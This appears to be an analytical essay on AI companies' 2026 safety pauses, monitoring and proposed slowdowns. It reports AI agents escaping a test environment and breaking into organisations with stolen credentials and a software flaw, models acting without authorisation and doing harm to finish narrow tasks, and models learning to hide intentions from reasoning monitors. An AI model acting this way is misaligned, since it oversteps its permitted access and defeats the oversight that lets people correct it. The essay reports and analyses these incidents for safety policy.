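The July attack on Hugging Face triggered the slowdown. OpenAI's agents left a closed testing environment and broke in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and reported on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. More than 1,000 people in the technology industry signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026).

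### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI first stopped some research in which its models could run code or go online. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI soon restored a more limited system and reviewed each project before letting it resume. For two weeks, OpenAI also stopped training the latest models it planned to release with reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. Some of that training had already restarted when OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while OpenAI used smaller runs to check its models' behaviour and its safeguards.

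Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, wrote that the company had "shifted resources towards safety". OpenAI's post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, has a section on advancing alignment research. But according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, OpenAI says it used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weak points and extend its monitoring, which is mostly not alignment research.

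Improving the test environment's security was a sensible use of two weeks, because it makes a repeat of the July attack less likely. Most alignment projects need much longer. Open Philanthropy expected the ones it funded in 2025 to take between six months and two years.

The new monitoring system is supposed to warn staff within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour. It covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as running the monitored models, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Superalignment pledge of 2023 used the same percentage, but it was for research rather than ongoing operations. A company that counts all safety work together could still use monitoring to help meet such a pledge.

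Monitoring also depends on alignment research. The new system reads a model's written reasoning, but according to ARY News, OpenAI's research in 2025 found that a model which knows about the monitoring can learn to hide its intentions there. Research is needed to find out when that happens and how to prevent it.

The August pause probably did OpenAI little harm. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon, and that the delay would affect later ones. Some readers suspected that the announcement was marketing or an excuse for a disappointing training run, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they were right. But it was a bad time for OpenAI to look slow, because its investors were already unhappy with its growth and its operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second.

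OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping the training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It later cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. Holding back a nearly sellable model costs more than postponing a training run, so the halted rollout is better evidence that OpenAI was willing to lose money for the sake of caution.

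It is less clear how OpenAI organised its safety staff. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had dissolved its Preparedness team, which judged whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied the report, and a spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. OpenAI had closed other safety teams in 2024, so outsiders had some reason to ask whether it had closed this one too.

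### Anthropic's pauses and its engineers

Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it blamed its incidents on poor operational security and on two alignment problems. Its models reasoned their way to conclusions that suited them, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

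Anthropic had described both problems in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about how its models behave in tests, but had not fixed them before they led to break-ins. So more research on detection would not have been enough.

The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. A donor would have needed months to recruit that many people from outside. But the move wasn't a large investment in alignment research, because security engineers can make it harder for an agent to get out of a test environment or for a thief to copy a model's weights, but this work doesn't change what the agent tries to do. Product engineers may also have been unsuited to alignment research, at least without training, whereas they could be useful in security almost at once.

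Anthropic sets some of its research goals publicly. One was to build, by 1 January 2027, a system that could match all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined at finding jailbreaks. The company had only "moderate confidence" of success, but it finished on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The system tests safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, so it protects against misuse. The problem also had a clear score, and automated methods do best on problems of that kind.

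### The missing figures

No frontier company is known to have published a 2026 figure for its alignment staff, its alignment budget or the share of its compute used for alignment. This makes reports of people moving to safety work hard to interpret, since outsiders don't know how many were doing it before.

Suppose 40 people move to alignment research at a company, and λ = 0.5 as in the earlier examples. If the company already had 100 alignment researchers, progress speeds up by 18%, since 1.4^0.5 ≈ 1.18. If it already had 400, progress speeds up by 5%. Both figures assume that the newcomers need no training and that compute grows along with the staff.

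Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If 1% of that went to alignment, it came to about $90 million in six months, more than half of what Coefficient's technical safety team gave away in all of 2025. At 5%, it came to almost $450 million. Only Anthropic knows the actual share, and the choice between 1% and 5% would matter more to the field than most grants.

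Lack of money did not hold Anthropic back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had $131 billion on hand before its shares went on sale. He thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance stockholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects. Its managers therefore have more freedom than most companies' managers to spend on alignment at the expense of profit.

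### The second essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks before training or using a new frontier model, have outsiders test their models, and let evaluators work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement, and would let the government block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. He also described what Anthropic was doing without such a law.

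Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes a promise to extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress". After training a model more capable than any previous one, the company would also try waiting 14 days before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models but kept updating its existing ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

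Anthropic had also already reassigned dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and over 100 more were to follow, including some senior technical leaders. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the first group came mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). This looks more promising for alignment than the August move, because these people know how to train large models, which experiments like the 2025 auditing study require. But Amodei did not say how many of them would work on alignment.

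As part of its other work, Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues and set up restricted computing clusters to protect its weights. It was also improving its training data and reinforcement learning environments to make its models better aligned and, before adopting new algorithms, checking whether they would make the models harder to monitor. The six weeks are especially useful for improving the training data, because changes to it have to be ready before pretraining starts.

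The waiting period exempts Anthropic's alignment, security and safety researchers, who can use a new model as soon as the company clears it for internal use. For two weeks, automated alignment researchers could therefore run on a better model than the agents working on capabilities. At the April experiment's rate of $22 an hour per agent, running 1,000 agents around the clock for those two weeks would cost about $7.4 million. People would still need to check the results.

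Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify any of this. Outsiders never saw the original November date, and the company decides when the work is good enough and which research counts as safety research. The decision about what counts as safety research matters most, because a better reinforcement learning environment may improve both alignment and capabilities. Amodei suggests that an embedded evaluator could judge such cases, but Mowshowitz reports that AI companies have withheld full employee access from evaluators to protect their intellectual property.

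The article also points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors on 26 October, giving the protection of its weights as the reason. By 30 November the reasons included alignment. Even this critic believes that Anthropic really postponed something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

### How much time the steps would gain

Eli Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated how long these steps would delay two milestones. The first is an AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which would fully automate AI research. The second is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait the whole time AI was taking over its own development, the median delay would be about two weeks for the first milestone and four for the second. The postponed pretraining run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two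 or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Postponing pretraining by six weeks can delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days, because the company's researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime. The run that starts in January will be better than the one that would have started in November. On these figures, Anthropic has to postpone pretraining by two or three weeks to delay dangerous capabilities by one day.

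The 14-day wait also costs less than 14 days each time, because capabilities research continues with the previous model. Suppose that each new model would make this research 30% faster. Waiting two weeks for it then loses

14 × (1 − 1/1.3) ≈ 3.2 days.

After six such models the company is about 19 days behind. If each model made research only 10% faster, it would be about 8 days behind. The numbers are invented, but they show why a short wait before every model can set a company back more than a longer delay that happens once. They also suggest why the second milestone is delayed more, since more models come before it and each one probably matters more as AI does more of the research.

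Lifland's estimates come from a computer model of the same feedback between AI and AI research. Its results depend on how much AI already speeds up the research and how quickly that effect will grow, and neither is well known. The best outside measurement comes from METR, which spent several weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Lifland warns that his figures are medians of wide distributions. They are good enough to show that the steps gain weeks, not years, but I would not put much weight on the difference between two weeks and four.

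The delay is small compared with the speedup METR found. If Anthropic now moves twice as fast, a capability that would have taken two more years at the old speed takes one, and the company's own steps add back only a few weeks.

Amodei's proposed law would do more by making every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if the government extended the wait. Lifland estimates that such a rule would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five, on the generous assumptions that it started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. Even then, the delay would be less than half the shorter period that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. The rest would have to come from the power to block dangerous models, or from longer waits.

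### Slowing down together

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. But it suggests that a company can announce a short delay without its share price falling.

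A long delay is harder for a company to make alone. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, describes one method as "burning a lead", in which a company that is ahead uses its lead time for safety work. The delay can last only as long as the lead. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks may already be a large part of any lead Anthropic has.

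On the same day, OpenAI called for common limits. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people and said these could rise as safeguards improve. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. They suggested comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and by other tests. They did not propose a specific number or date.

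Carlsmith thinks cooperation may be easier than the incentive argument suggested. That argument treated the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so cooperation looked nearly hopeless. He imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, you have a reason to rush too, because that lowers the risk from 60% to 50%. But if the rival waits, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, which would rarely be worth it.

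Each side then wants to do what it expects the other to do, so a credible promise to wait can change the outcome. The same could be true of companies, which gives announcements like those of 30 November some value even when the delays are small. Such promises fail if one company doesn't believe in the danger, because that company will race anyway. Carlsmith adds that waiting keeps the risk low only if both sides use the time to make AI safer, so alignment research has to continue during the slowdown.

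### How much time is needed

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about what a slowdown of a year or two would achieve. His group doubts that researchers are that close to knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the research. It thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he concludes that a long enough slowdown would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead.

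The two sides are partly discussing different goals. Amodei wrote that a year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk, but he did not say how long it would take to make it "very small". Lifland reads Amodei as implying that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough, but acknowledges that Amodei never says so.

The table shows how far apart those two goals can be if the risk of catastrophe starts at 20%, as in Bostrom's example, and alignment research removes the same share of the remaining risk every year.

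| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk after one year | Risk after two years | Years until the risk is below 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 18% | 16% | 51 |
| 30% | 14% | 10% | 15 |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 8 |
| 90% | 2% | 0.2% | 3 |

Amodei and Lifland are both right in the middle two rows. Two extra years cut the risk by half or three-quarters, which most people would call a great reduction, but making the risk very small still takes 8 to 15 years. Amodei is too optimistic in the first row, even about the modest goal, and Lifland is too pessimistic in the last.

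Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, and the share may change from year to year. If researchers solve the easy problems first, the risk falls fastest in the early years and the last part takes longer to remove than the table suggests. If Soares is right that alignment depends on a few long pieces of conceptual work, the risk might hardly fall for years and then drop suddenly.

Carlsmith's position fits the middle rows. He argues that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference, and that technical research deserves serious effort even if alignment proves hard. He also accepts that considerable risk may remain when the downsides of waiting longer become too great.

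Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he finds no explanation of why Amodei expects the same for superintelligence. In his essay, Amodei says the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. This is a good argument that people can lower the risk, but it doesn't show how low they can get it.

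Lifland and Amodei also disagree about what to do under uncertainty. Lifland wants to prevent dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. Amodei believes that Anthropic can build it safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". An extra year could greatly reduce the actual risk without producing the confidence Lifland asks for. A company that believed it could build the AI safely could then continue under Amodei's rule but not under Lifland's.

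Amodei's rule works only if the company notices that it is wrong, and Mowshowitz sees no reason to assume it would. Some evidence supports him, since Anthropic's automated evaluations had already missed one severely misaligned version of its model.
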